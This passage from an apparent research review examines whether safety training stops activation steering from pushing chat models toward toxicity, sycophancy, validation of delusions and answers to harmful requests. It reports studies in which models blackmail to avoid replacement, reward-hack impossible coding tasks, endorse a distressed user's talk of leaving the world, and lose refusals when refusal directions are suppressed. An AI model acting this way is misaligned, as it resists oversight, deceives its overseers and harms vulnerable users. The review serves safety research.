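Steering often fails even on behaviors that safety training doesn't suppress, so one failure to steer toward toxic text is weaker evidence that safety training caused it. Tan and colleagues (2024) measured steerability as a slope, which is useful here because it doesn't depend on the starting point. For each multiple-choice question, they subtracted the model's score for the other answer from its score for the answer that shows the behavior, then fitted a straight line to this difference across several steering strengths.

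The slopes varied widely between behaviors, and some were close to zero. One of the less steerable datasets tests whether a model prefers a smaller reward now to a larger one later, which has little to do with refusing harmful requests. Steering also worked better on some datasets when the desired answer was labeled A and on others when it was labeled B, even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels in the data used to compute each vector.

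They tested two chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, and found that the same behaviors tended to be steerable in both, with a rank correlation of 0.769. They concluded that steerability depends mostly on the dataset rather than the model. This weakens the case for safety training as the main cause but doesn't rule it out, because the two developers may well have trained against the same behaviors. Like the summarization study, this one is limited by not testing base models.

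Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for properties of the training examples that predict whether a vector will work. The thesis covers 36 multiple-choice datasets and one model, Llama-2-7B-Chat. One good predictor is how closely the individual differences dᵢ between paired activations agree with their mean, v:

agreement = average of (dᵢ · v) / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖v‖)

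Each term is a cosine, which equals 1 when the two directions match and 0 when they are perpendicular. In the earlier example, the differences (4, 2) and (2, 6) had the mean (3, 4). Their cosines with the mean are 0.89 and 0.95, for an agreement of 0.92. The differences (9, −2) and (−3, 10) have the same mean, so they give the same steering vector. But their cosines with it are 0.41 and 0.59, for an agreement of 0.50, so the vector describes neither example well.

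The other predictor is how cleanly the positive and negative examples separate along the steering direction. Braun suggests that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents a behavior. Toxicity could easily be such a case, since it includes threats, obscenity, personal insults and attacks on groups, which a model may represent separately. Better examples might not solve the problem. Braun tried seven ways of prompting for the training activations, and the resulting vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well.

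Calculating both predictors for the summarization vectors would take little compute. If the toxicity vector scored as well as the sentiment vector, poor vector quality would be a less plausible explanation. But the predictors come from multiple-choice questions and may not work as well for whole summaries.

### Telling the explanations apart

Two more tests would distinguish between most of these explanations. The first would repeat the toxicity experiment on base models. The second would steer chat models toward a harmless style that is just as rare in summaries, such as pirate slang.

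| Explanation | Base model steered toward toxicity | Chat model steered toward pirate slang |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Becomes toxic at a lower strength than the chat model | Changes style at ordinary strengths |
| Rarity | Needs about the same strength as the chat model | Also needs a high strength |
| Poor toxicity vector | Breaks down before becoming toxic | Depends on the quality of the slang vector |

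The experiment should also apply the slang vector to the base model, because post-training may make summaries more formal in general. Suppose the chat model needs a relative steering strength 0.10 higher than its base model to produce toxic text, and 0.08 higher to produce pirate slang. Most of the toxicity gap would then come from a general tendency toward ordinary prose, and only about 0.02 would be specific to toxicity.

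## Steering toward harmful advice, flattery and validation

A model that resists toxic wording may still agree with a user who is wrong. Someone who tells a chatbot that they have awakened its consciousness, or that they have put their retirement savings into a new cryptocurrency, wants to hear that they are right, and models don't learn to refuse that. If the coverage claim is correct and chat models resist steering only toward outputs that safety training addressed, they should be easier to steer toward agreement than toward abuse.

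Experimenters have steered chat models into flattery, invented facts, blackmail and agreement with delusions, in one case raising the rate from about 20% of answers to 80%. They have also steered chat models into answering requests they normally refuse, so steering can produce outputs that safety training targets. Validation starts from a much higher rate, though, which may account for most of the difference.

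### Why validation is a separate test

*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), which simulates conversations with users who are developing delusions, divides the process into four phases. In the second, the user begins to voice delusional ideas and looks to the model for validation. In the third, the beliefs harden and the user starts to treat the model as their only confidant. The paper notes that a model's guardrails may well block explicitly harmful queries, but that users can also make requests implicitly.

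Post-training may make models more likely to agree with users, as DPO did in Olmo 3. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) notes that training on human feedback can make models more sycophantic.

By some measures, models often agree with users even without steering. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), a Gemma 3 model abandoned 40.7% of its initially correct answers when a user challenged them, and a Llama 3.2 model abandoned 51.7%. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three sets of multiple-choice questions in which the user first stated an opinion. The model's answer matched that opinion 69% to 97% of the time, depending on the set.

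Endorsing a dangerous plan is different from giving in on a fact or an opinion, and a newer model did much better at avoiding it. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with messages from three users. One had invested all their retirement savings in a cryptocurrency, one was ignoring weeks of chest pain, and one planned to drive through the night after 24 hours without sleep. The unsteered model began all three replies with concern or a direct warning. Post-training probably discourages some kinds of validation in some models, so a steering study needs to measure how often the unsteered model shows the exact behavior being studied.

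### Early sycophancy steering and persona vectors

In 2023, *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering* tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF. The steering vector was the mean difference between activations on sycophantic and non-sycophantic texts. When a user suggested eating only dessert at every meal, the unsteered model warned about sugar and weight gain, while the steered model called it a great idea. On 200 questions about common misconceptions, two judge models rated the answers as less truthful as steering toward sycophancy increased. The text stayed mostly fluent at moderate strengths, but stronger steering tended to cause grammatical errors and repeated words.

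A reader commented that Meta probably hadn't bothered to train against obvious sycophancy, and that such training might have removed it. If so, the experiment mainly shows that steering works where safety training is absent, which is consistent with the blocking, threshold and coverage claims. But the vector also made the model more willing to share opinions on subjective questions, which doesn't fit this explanation because, according to the post, RLHF had deliberately taught the model to decline those questions.

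The persona vectors pipeline automates the method. Given a trait's name and description, it generates prompts that bring out the trait or its opposite, then takes the difference between the resulting activations. Anthropic tested vectors for malice (which it calls "evil"), sycophancy and hallucination in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Adding the vectors led the models to write about unethical acts, flatter the user and make up information.

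Malice is the most informative of these traits because developers almost certainly train against it. The published examples show that steering a chat model with its own malice vector has an effect, so the model has not learned to suppress malice under every internal disturbance. Examples can't show how often steering succeeds or how much stronger it must be to produce malice than flattery.

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

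Most steering studies use small open models, which may have had less safety training than the models people use every day. Sofroniew and colleagues studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a frontier model at the time. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write short stories in which a character feels that emotion. They computed each emotion's vector by averaging the activations over its stories and subtracting the average across all emotions. They also removed directions along which activations varied a lot in emotionally neutral text. They report that these vectors causally influence sycophancy, blackmail and reward hacking (passing a test by a trick that doesn't solve the task).

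*The Geometry of Yes*, a follow-up study on open models, summarizes the finding that vectors for pleasant emotions ("happy", "loving" and "calm") promote sycophancy in Claude, and that suppressing such emotions reduces it but makes the model harsher. The "loving" vector is also active in ordinary conversation. It rose at the start of Claude's replies in all eight test conversations, including those in which Claude warned the user about the cryptocurrency and the chest pain. The same representation can accompany a caring objection in normal use and promote flattery when an experimenter amplifies it.

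Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, describes the blackmail test, in which the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. The model reads that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Across a set of such scenarios, an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail 22% of the time without steering. Adding the "desperate" vector raised this rate and adding "calm" lowered it. Subtracting "calm" produced especially extreme messages.

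Moderate steering toward "anger" increased blackmail, but at high strength the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. An experimenter who counted only blackmail would see the rate fall and might conclude that the model was resisting, even though it was still doing harm.

The same two vectors also affected reward hacking. On programming tasks with requirements that no legitimate solution could meet, steering with "desperate" increased cheating and steering with "calm" reduced it. Some of the cheating under "desperate" came with methodical reasoning and no sign of emotion, so a coherence check would not have flagged it.

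These results show that steering can increase harmful behavior in a large commercial model, but they are a weak test of whether safety training blocks steering. The snapshot tested already blackmails in about a fifth of cases without steering, so its training wasn't preventing that behavior to begin with. The released model rarely blackmails, so it would have been a harder test.

### Steering toward agreement with delusions and bad plans

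*The Geometry of Yes* comes closest to a direct test of harmful validation. It steered Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Gemma 3 27B on 100 prompts, 20 each on delusional claims, beliefs that the world isn't real, bad business ideas, pseudoscience and whether code is correct. A judge model labeled each reply as sycophantic, appropriate or a refusal, and separately as warm, neutral or harsh. A reply counted as sycophantic if it agreed with or validated a false or questionable premise.

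Without steering, about 20% of Qwen's replies and 17% of Gemma's were sycophantic. Steering along a "compliance" direction (the average of the approval-seeking, validation-seeking and people-pleasing vectors) raised these rates to about 80% and 62%. The post's Gemma figure is limited to steering strengths at which the model was stable. The judge didn't score coherence, so the rates may include some incoherent replies. Even without steering, Qwen was more sycophantic when the user pushed back in a second message with hurt or frustration but no new evidence.

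A direction called "compliance" seems an obvious cause of sycophancy, but the post found that it probably isn't the cause. The compliance direction overlaps with the direction for positive emotions such as happiness and pride. To separate them, the post subtracted the shared part:

r = c − (c · p) p

A vector can increase a behavior entirely through its overlap with another vector. Suppose the positive-emotion direction is p = (1, 0) and the compliance direction is c = (0.8, 0.6), both of length 1. Removing c's component along p leaves r = (0, 0.6). Suppose also that each unit of the first coordinate adds 2 to the log-odds of a sycophantic reply and each unit of the second subtracts 0.5. Adding c then raises the log-odds by 1.6 − 0.3 = 1.3, even though adding r alone lowers them by 0.3.

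The experiment followed this pattern. The positive-emotion direction still increased sycophancy after its compliance component was removed, while the remaining compliance direction no longer did. The post calls this a reversal, but Qwen's sycophancy rate fell only from about 20% to 18%. It is safer to conclude that approval-seeking alone doesn't raise sycophancy in that model. The replies stayed warm, so a model can agree less with users without becoming harsh. Qwen became harsher only when steered strongly away from positive emotion, and Gemma never did.

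If warmth causes the increase in agreement, post-training that makes assistants friendly could also make validation easier to induce. The post similarly suggests that RLHF ties a pleasant tone to deference when the user and the model disagree. It didn't test this, and a test would need the base models.

### Attempts that failed or worked poorly

Steering toward or away from agreement doesn't always work. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) finds no direction that reliably controls whether two small models give in to pushback. It also reports a sixfold difference between model families and argues that "sycophancy" covers several distinct behaviors. A vector that makes a model flatter its user may therefore do little to make it abandon a correct answer.

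*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* found that steering to reduce sycophancy worked best on attention heads. Steering the MLPs, the other main component of each layer, sometimes left the model worse than no steering. Safety training can't explain this failure, because the experimenters were steering the model toward better behavior.

*Don't Lose Focus* (2026) offers more support for the hypothesis. Its tests use multiple-choice questions about undesirable traits and common misconceptions. On these, undesirable behavior is often easy to suppress but harder to amplify in instruction-tuned models, as the threshold claim predicts. But the paper makes this observation while describing its test data and includes no base model for comparison, so the asymmetry could also arise because rare behavior is generally hard to make common.

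### Vectors from narrowly fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning a chat model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as programs with security flaws, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering could have the same effect. They took vectors from models fine-tuned on insecure code and added them to the original chat models without changing those models' weights.

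The study tested six models on two collections of harmful requests, StrongREJECT (313 requests) and HEx-PHI (300), which cover areas such as malware, fraud and illegal goods. Refusal training addresses requests like these, but not validation. The outcome was the share of all answers that a judge model rated as harmful and coherent.

| Chat model | StrongREJECT, unsteered | StrongREJECT, steered | HEx-PHI, unsteered | HEx-PHI, steered |
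|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0% | 18.2% | 0.3% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3% | 19.8% | 0.0% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 1.6% | 57.5% | 4.3% | 62.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9% | 11.2% | 2.7% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 20.5% | 4.3% | 34.0% |

Steering increased coherent harmful answers in every model on both tests, which refutes the claim that safety training blocks such steering for these models and requests. Steering also produced more of these answers than fine-tuning on insecure code did. In Qwen3.5-27B, the steered original gave coherent harmful answers to 23.3% of the StrongREJECT requests, and the fine-tuned version did so for 19.8%. Vectors from models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations also made Qwen3.5-27B more harmful.

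A control experiment makes it unlikely that just any sufficiently strong disturbance would have had the same effect. When Cao and colleagues applied the vector from a model fine-tuned on secure code in the same way, Qwen3.5-27B gave no coherent harmful answers on either test. All but one of its 613 answers were coherent. Fine-tuning on secure code weakened the model's refusals somewhat, with harmful rates of 9.9% and 15%, but applying the vector to the original model didn't reproduce this effect.

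They also steered Qwen3.5-27B at five strengths on the StrongREJECT requests. At the weakest, all 313 answers were coherent and one was harmful. At the middle strength, 117 (37%) were both coherent and harmful. The next strength produced 40 such answers. The strongest produced none, because it left almost no coherent text; only four answers passed the coherence check. Someone who tried only the weakest and strongest settings would have seen a model that stayed safe until its text broke down, and might have taken this as proof of the blocking claim.

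The table isn't a ranking of the models by robustness, because the experimenters used the same raw coefficient in every model but applied it in different places. The two tests also define harm differently. StrongREJECT answers counted as harmful at any score above zero, while HEx-PHI answers counted only at the highest score on a five-point scale.

These vectors represent what changed in a model when fine-tuning damaged its behavior, whereas a toxicity vector computed from polite and abusive passages represents a kind of text. They may include both what weakens refusals and what makes answers harmful. Chat models that seem resistant to one vector may still be steered by another, which makes it more plausible that a poor vector explains Braun and colleagues' toxicity result.

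### Drift away from the assistant persona

Models can also end up validating delusions without anyone altering their activations. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They recorded activations while each model answered as itself and while it played characters from a list of 275, such as a consultant, a ghost or a trickster. The Assistant Axis is the direction given by the mean activation for the ordinary assistant minus the mean for the characters. A model's position along it measures how much the model is acting as its usual self. Base models have a similar direction.

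They then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the assistant end of the axis in conversations about coding and writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. The latest user message predicted much of a model's position on the axis (R² between 0.53 and 0.77), but little of the change from its previous position (R² of 0.10). Emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on its own experience tended to move it away from the assistant end, while practical questions tended to keep it there.

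In one of these conversations, a user became convinced that they were developing a new theory of AI sentience. Qwen hedged at first, but after the user mentioned that relatives were worried, it assured the user that they weren't losing touch with reality and called them a pioneer. In another, a distressed user became attached to Llama and began to withdraw from other people. When the user spoke of leaving the world behind, Llama endorsed the idea instead of treating it as a possible emergency. Both models had drifted far from the assistant end of the axis by then.

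These are case studies with simulated users, so they can't show how often such failures happen, but they do show that ordinary text can lead a chat model to give harmful validation. Safety training therefore doesn't completely block such output, and steering may need to supply only part of the influence that produces it.

### Steering away from the assistant

Lu and colleagues also steered the models directly along the axis, testing them on 1,100 persona jailbreaks, which are prompts that ask a model to play a character who would comply with a harmful request. Without steering, these jailbreaks produced harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without a jailbreak. Steering toward the assistant substantially reduced harmful answers, usually by making the model answer harmlessly rather than refuse. Steering away raised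 the rate only slightly, and the text deteriorated at high steering strengths.

Three things explain the small increase better than resistance does. The jailbreak had already assigned the model another character, so steering away from the assistant added little. In the most vulnerable model, the rate also had little room to rise. Most importantly, steering away from the assistant doesn't determine which character the model takes on instead. Angels and demons are about equally far from the assistant on the axis, but a model that had been playing a demon was more willing to answer harmful questions than one that had been playing an angel. Across many characters, distance from the assistant correlated only moderately with harmful answers on the next turn (r between 0.39 and 0.52).

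A stronger test of the hypothesis would be to steer models away from the assistant persona while they talk to a user with delusional beliefs. The steering experiments used role-play prompts and jailbreaks, and in the conversations with vulnerable users, the models drifted without any steering.

### Activation capping

To prevent drift, Lu and colleagues developed activation capping, which steers a model only when it has moved too far from the assistant:

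h' = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, rescaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest permitted value of the activation's component along it. Despite its name, capping enforces a minimum. Suppose that v = (0.6, 0.8) and τ = 10. The activation (12, 5) has a component of 7.2 + 4 = 11.2 along v, so capping leaves it unchanged. The activation (6, 5) has a component of 7.6, which is 2.4 below τ, so capping adds 2.4v and gives (7.44, 6.92), whose component is exactly 10. Ordinary steering would move both activations by the same amount.

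The floor is close to the model's average value when it answers as the assistant. In Qwen and Llama, capping reduced harmful answers to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. A cut of that size from the three models' unsteered rates would still leave roughly 26% to 35% of answers harmful. Some of the harm evidently doesn't depend on how far the model is from the assistant end of the axis.

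When they replayed the troubling conversations with capping on, Qwen's reply to the sentience theory was suitably hedged, and Llama's reply acknowledged the user's distress and suggested contact with other people. The user's messages were the same, so the different replies are evidence that drift helped cause the validation. This is stronger evidence than the drift measurements alone, but it comes from a handful of conversations, and a real user might have responded differently to the new replies.

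### Are advice and validation easier to induce than toxic text?

No known study has steered a single chat model toward toxic text, harmful advice and validation under the same protocol. Braun and colleagues got almost no coherent toxic summaries with a neutral prompt, while others have found high rates of validation. But these studies used different models, vectors, prompts and measures.

Harmful requests and validation are somewhat easier to compare, because results exist for related models. The last column of this table shows how far steering moved the log-odds.

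| Output | Model | Unsteered | Steered | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 20% | 80% | 2.8 |
| Harmful requests (StrongREJECT) | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 1.6% | 57.5% | 4.4 |
| Validation | Gemma 3 27B | 17% | 62% | 2.1 |
| Harmful requests (StrongREJECT) | Gemma 3 12B | 2.9% | 11.2% | 1.4 |

In both families, steering produced more validation than harmful help, although the log-odds of validation shifted more only in the Gemma models. In the Qwen models, the log-odds of answering harmful requests shifted more. Validation ended at a higher rate partly because it was more common before steering. A model that validates false claims 20% of the time needs a log-odds shift of 1.4 to reach 50%, while one that answers 1.6% of harmful requests needs a shift of 4.1. The studies differ too much for the table to show whether safety training also changes the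 effect of each unit of steering.

Sun and colleagues avoid some of these differences by measuring both refusal and agreement while steering one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, along one direction. The direction they computed represents emotional arousal, meaning intensity. Raising arousal reduced refusals of harmful requests from 86.5% to 59.5%, a shift of 1.5 in log-odds. At the same strength, agreement with the user's political opinions rose only from 78% to 84%, a shift of 0.4. Lowering arousal by the same amount increased refusal and reduced agreement, each by about 0.8 in log-odds.

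Steering reduced refusals more easily than it increased agreement, the opposite of what we might expect if safety training protected refusals but not agreement. However, the experiment wasn't designed to test this. The arousal axis may simply be better aligned with refusal than with agreement, the opinion questions were multiple choice, and fewer refusals don't necessarily mean more harmful help. Strong steering also broke many answers to the refusal tests, 29% to 71% at the strongest arousal settings compared with fewer than 2% under weaker steering. The rates above come from a strength in between.

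*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) makes the broadest comparison of behaviors. It uses the persona-vector method to steer Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 of them, including sycophancy, deception, manipulation, personality traits, writing styles and impressions of public figures. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the behavior. The misaligned behaviors averaged 71.3 with steering and 69.4 when a prompt asked for them. With steering, harmless personality traits averaged 90.8 and impressions of public figures averaged 51.4. Hallucination, power-seeking and sycophancy were among the behaviors for which steering outscored prompting by the most.

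These averages suggest no special barrier against misaligned behavior, since the model was harder to steer into imitating Marie Curie than into behaving badly. But average coherence across all behaviors was 49.3 with steering, compared with about 88 with prompting, so many of the high-scoring answers may have been incoherent. Refusals also counted as missing data. If those include refusals by the steered model, the averages leave out the cases in which safety training worked.

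When Bas and Novak varied the steering strength, the misaligned behaviors were weaker at their peak than writing styles and stock characters, and they faded at lower strengths. This resembles the toxicity result, in which the text deteriorated before the trait appeared, although this experiment didn't include toxic text. But personality traits showed the same pattern as the misaligned behaviors, and there is no obvious reason why safety training would suppress extraversion or conscientiousness.

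*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) provides much of what a direct comparison would need. It applies five steering methods to three chat models and measures nine areas of safety, including sycophancy and agreement with toxic statements about social groups. It steers models to weaken refusals and to reduce bias and hallucination, and measures sycophancy only as a side effect. Even so, the group of social behaviors that includes sycophancy was the most easily disturbed, with scores worsening by up to 76%. Steering toward sycophancy and toxic writing, while measuring each behavior's rate without steering and checking coherence, would test the coverage claim much more directly.

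## Interventions on refusal and on what triggers it

Cao and colleagues steered chat models into answering harmful requests, but their vectors may have both weakened refusals and made the answers more harmful. Other experiments intervene only on refusal or on the internal signals that trigger it. They test whether safety training blocks steering on harmful requests, where the prompt already asks for the harm and steering only has to stop the model from refusing. They provide less evidence about toxic summaries or harmful validation, where the model usually isn't refusing to begin with.

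### The refusal direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) found that refusal in thirteen open chat models depended largely on one direction in activation space, which separates requests a model refuses from requests it answers. Suppressing this direction made the models refuse less and give unsafe answers. Some of the models had learned to refuse through supervised fine-tuning and others through preference optimization, so the result isn't specific to one kind of safety training.

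Strengthening the direction had the opposite effect. A Gemma model then refused to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

This was early evidence against the blocking claim, because Arditi and colleagues graded answers for safety as well as refusal. The intervention barely changed the models' scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics, so it hadn't broken them. The researchers didn't know what the direction represents, and suggested it could be "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. They also warned that the result might not extend to larger or proprietary models.

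*The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) audited the single-direction account in five models and confirmed all 30 of the statements it had registered in advance, some of which were negative. Two small SmolLM2 models refused only 6% and 48% of harmful requests before any intervention, and no candidate direction made either model refuse half of the harmless ones. A strong refusal direction may therefore exist only in models that already refuse reliably. The audit counted stock phrases at the start of each answer, so it measured refusal but not harm.

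### Several directions with similar effects

Later studies found more than one refusal direction per model. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 chat models for cones of directions. A cone contains every combination of a few basis directions with non-negative weights, and the search required each combination to control refusal by itself. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models, although more of the sampled directions controlled refusal poorly as the number of dimensions grew. Within the Qwen family, larger models supported cones with more dimensions.

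Perpendicular directions can still belong to the same mechanism. Wollschläger and colleagues found that suppressing one direction also weakened a perpendicular one in later layers. They therefore looked for directions they could suppress without changing the others anywhere in the network, and found several. Each new direction had less effect than the last, but in the model where they tested combinations, suppressing several together had more effect than suppressing one. They optimized all these directions toward the same target answers, so they may have missed other mechanisms. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) similarly reports that one direction no longer accounts for refusal in larger Qwen3 reasoning models.

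Models also decline requests for reasons other than safety. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of unsafe requests, incomplete questions and questions that treat the model as human. Pairs of directions typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were almost perpendicular. Yet steering toward refusal along any of them had nearly the same effect. In Gemma 2 9B, every direction raised the refusal rate above 90% for both harmful and benign prompts. The style of the refusals varied by direction, with one producing reminders that the model isn't human and another producing short expressions of confusion.

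The log-odds model explains how such different directions can act as a single control. Each unit of steering has effect a = w·v, where w now holds the weights with which the network reads refusal. If w = (0.18, 0.24), the perpendicular vectors (5, 0) and (0, 5) give a = 0.9 and a = 1.2. Both raise the log-odds of refusal, and so does any positive combination of them. Even a single mechanism therefore has a cone of directions that induce refusal, so the number of such directions is weak evidence about the number of mechanisms.

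When Joad and colleagues suppressed the direction for unsafe requests, refusals of unsafe requests fell sharply, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or unanswerable, or that treated the model as human. Using sparse autoencoders, they also found a core set of features common to all kinds of refusal and a larger set of specialized ones. The study covers three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

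If refusal depends on several partly independent mechanisms, a vector that acts on only one may fail where a better vector would succeed. Safety training apparently can affect how many mechanisms there are. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) studied a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 chat model and linked its concentrated refusal direction to the repetitive openings of refusals in the training data. Training on more varied openings spread refusal across more directions and made it harder to remove. This finding comes from only one small model, but it suggests why Qi and colleagues' models, which opened almost every refusal with the same few phrases, might be easy to steer.

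### Recognizing harm and declining to answer

The refusal direction could represent the judgment that a request is harmful, or only the tendency to decline. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that chat models represent the two separately. They examined requests that the models had handled wrongly, such as by refusing harmless ones. Activations at the end of the user's instruction grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the full prompt, after the formatting markers, grouped by whether the model went on to refuse.

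Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse a harmless request, so refusals alone don't show how the two differ. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question after the request, asking whether it could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction usually left it at "No".

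A reader of the researchers' summary objected that answering "No" isn't the same as refusing, and that the refusal direction had apparently failed to make the model decline. The researchers replied that they use "refusal direction" as a functional label, and that the direction may mainly produce words typical of refusals.

The harm question has given mixed results elsewhere. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that steering along a harm direction reversed 33% of the answers in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reversed 23% in a first test but none in a more careful one that matched vector lengths and included a random direction.

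*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) also supports the separation, without relying on this test. In a multilingual model, it found that information about harm was clearest in the middle layers. The change that accompanied refusal was nearly perpendicular to that information and grew toward the end of the network. The model detected harm in every language tested, but its refusal rate varied by language.

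A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks suppressed refusal while leaving the model's internal judgment of harm largely intact. For the blocking claim, this means recognizing harm isn't enough to prevent harmful output. To address this, *HARC* (2026) uses training that couples the harm and refusal directions.

Refusal may also depend on only part of the moral information a model represents. Reblitz-Richardson took pairs of similar requests that led to opposite moral judgments and swapped parts of their activations in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. Expanding the swap from one moral direction to sixteen raised its effect on moral judgment from 5% to 66% of the effect of a full swap. Its effect on refusal leveled off at about 24%, close to the effect of swapping the harm direction alone. In a comparable test on Llama-3.1-8B,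 however, the figures were 85% for refusal and 79% for judgment.

The OLMo result comes from 42 pairs, and the confidence interval for the overall difference between refusal and judgment includes zero. If the result holds, it supports the coverage claim for some models, because the refusal mechanism could miss harmful validation that the model would judge wrong if asked directly.

### The persona the model has adopted

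Whether a model refuses also depends on the character it is playing. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) steered two chat models toward a "compliant" persona and tested them on the 313 StrongREJECT requests. They classified an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock refusal phrase, as harmful compliance if it contained no such phrase but either of two safety classifiers flagged it, and as "degenerate" otherwise.

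| Model and condition | Refusal | Harmful compliance | Degenerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, unsteered | 97.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, steered | 1.6% | 42.2% | 56.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, steered, persona component then removed | 85.9% | 10.2% | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, steered, random component then removed | 1.6% | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, unsteered | 69.0% | 5.1% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, steered | 31.9% | 30.0% | 38.0% |
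| Qwen2.5-7B, steered, persona component then removed | 75.7% | 12.8% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, steered, random component then removed | 32.3% | 30.4% | 37.4% |

In Llama, steering cut refusals by 95.8 percentage points but raised harmful compliance by only 41.2 points. Of the 313 steered answers, five were refusals, 132 were harmful and 176 were degenerate. Counting every lost refusal as a harmful answer would overstate the increase in harmful compliance by more than a factor of two.

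Some of the answers classed as "degenerate" may be harmless evasions, or refusals in words that the phrase list missed, rather than gibberish. More than a quarter of Qwen's answers fell into this category without any steering, and both steered models answered all 50 harmless test questions coherently.

The harmful label is uncertain too. A separate judge rated how much harmful information each answer contained, from 0 to 3, and the steered Llama answers averaged 0.61. Even if the 132 flagged answers contained all the harmful information, they would average only about 1.4, between 1 (general background) and 2 (one useful but incomplete detail). When Zhong and Li also strengthened the refusal direction earlier in the network, the classifiers flagged nearly all of Llama's answers, but the average rating was 0.01, so most of those flags were probably false alarms.

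The 42.2% figure is therefore evidence against the blocking claim, but it probably overstates how often the model gave usable help. Cao and colleagues used a stricter measure on the same requests, counting only coherent harmful answers, and found a rate of 20.5% for Llama 3.1 8B, though with a different vector.

Removing the persona component shortly after adding it restored most refusals, while removing a random component did not. Zhong and Li conclude that the steered model still computes a refusal signal, but that the persona stops it from reaching the output. Their highest recovery, to 96.8% refusals in Llama, came from removing the component at the same point where steering had added it. This largely cancels the steering, so the result is less informative than the 85.9% in the table.

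It is also debatable how much this experiment shows about personas in general, since refusing less is part of what makes a persona compliant. The persona direction is only partly opposed to the refusal direction, with a cosine of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. Even so, adding a persona vector of length 5 in Llama would move the activation 0.9 units against refusal. The persona direction is almost perpendicular to the Assistant Axis of Lu and colleagues, which may help explain why steering away from the assistant raised harmful answers only slightly in their study, while steering toward a compliant character had a large effect here.

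### The model's picture of the user

An earlier study changed the model's impression of the person asking. In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 2 13B Chat on 100 requests, most of them harmful, worded to make their purpose less obvious. The unsteered model answered 39%. Steering it to treat the user as less selfish raised this to about 52%, while steering directly against refusal raised it to about 42% at most. The paper reports these as relative increases of 35% and 7.7%.

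The small effect of steering against refusal in Llama 2 13B Chat shows the limits of that method more than the strength of the model's safety training. Arditi and colleagues suppressed refusal in the same model using a different vector and a different kind of intervention.

Changing a model's picture of the user seems to affect how it interprets the request. Ghandeharioun and colleagues examined the model's internal representations and found that some user personas led to more charitable readings of dangerous questions. Steering had little effect on answers to harmless questions. Describing the user in the prompt worked much less well than steering, and most of the flattering descriptions they tried did not significantly increase the response rate.

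The study counted a response as unsafe if the model began to answer or indicated that it was willing to, and human raters agreed only moderately about which responses were harmful. The increase to 52% therefore doesn't show how often the model gave usable harmful advice.

### Written reasoning

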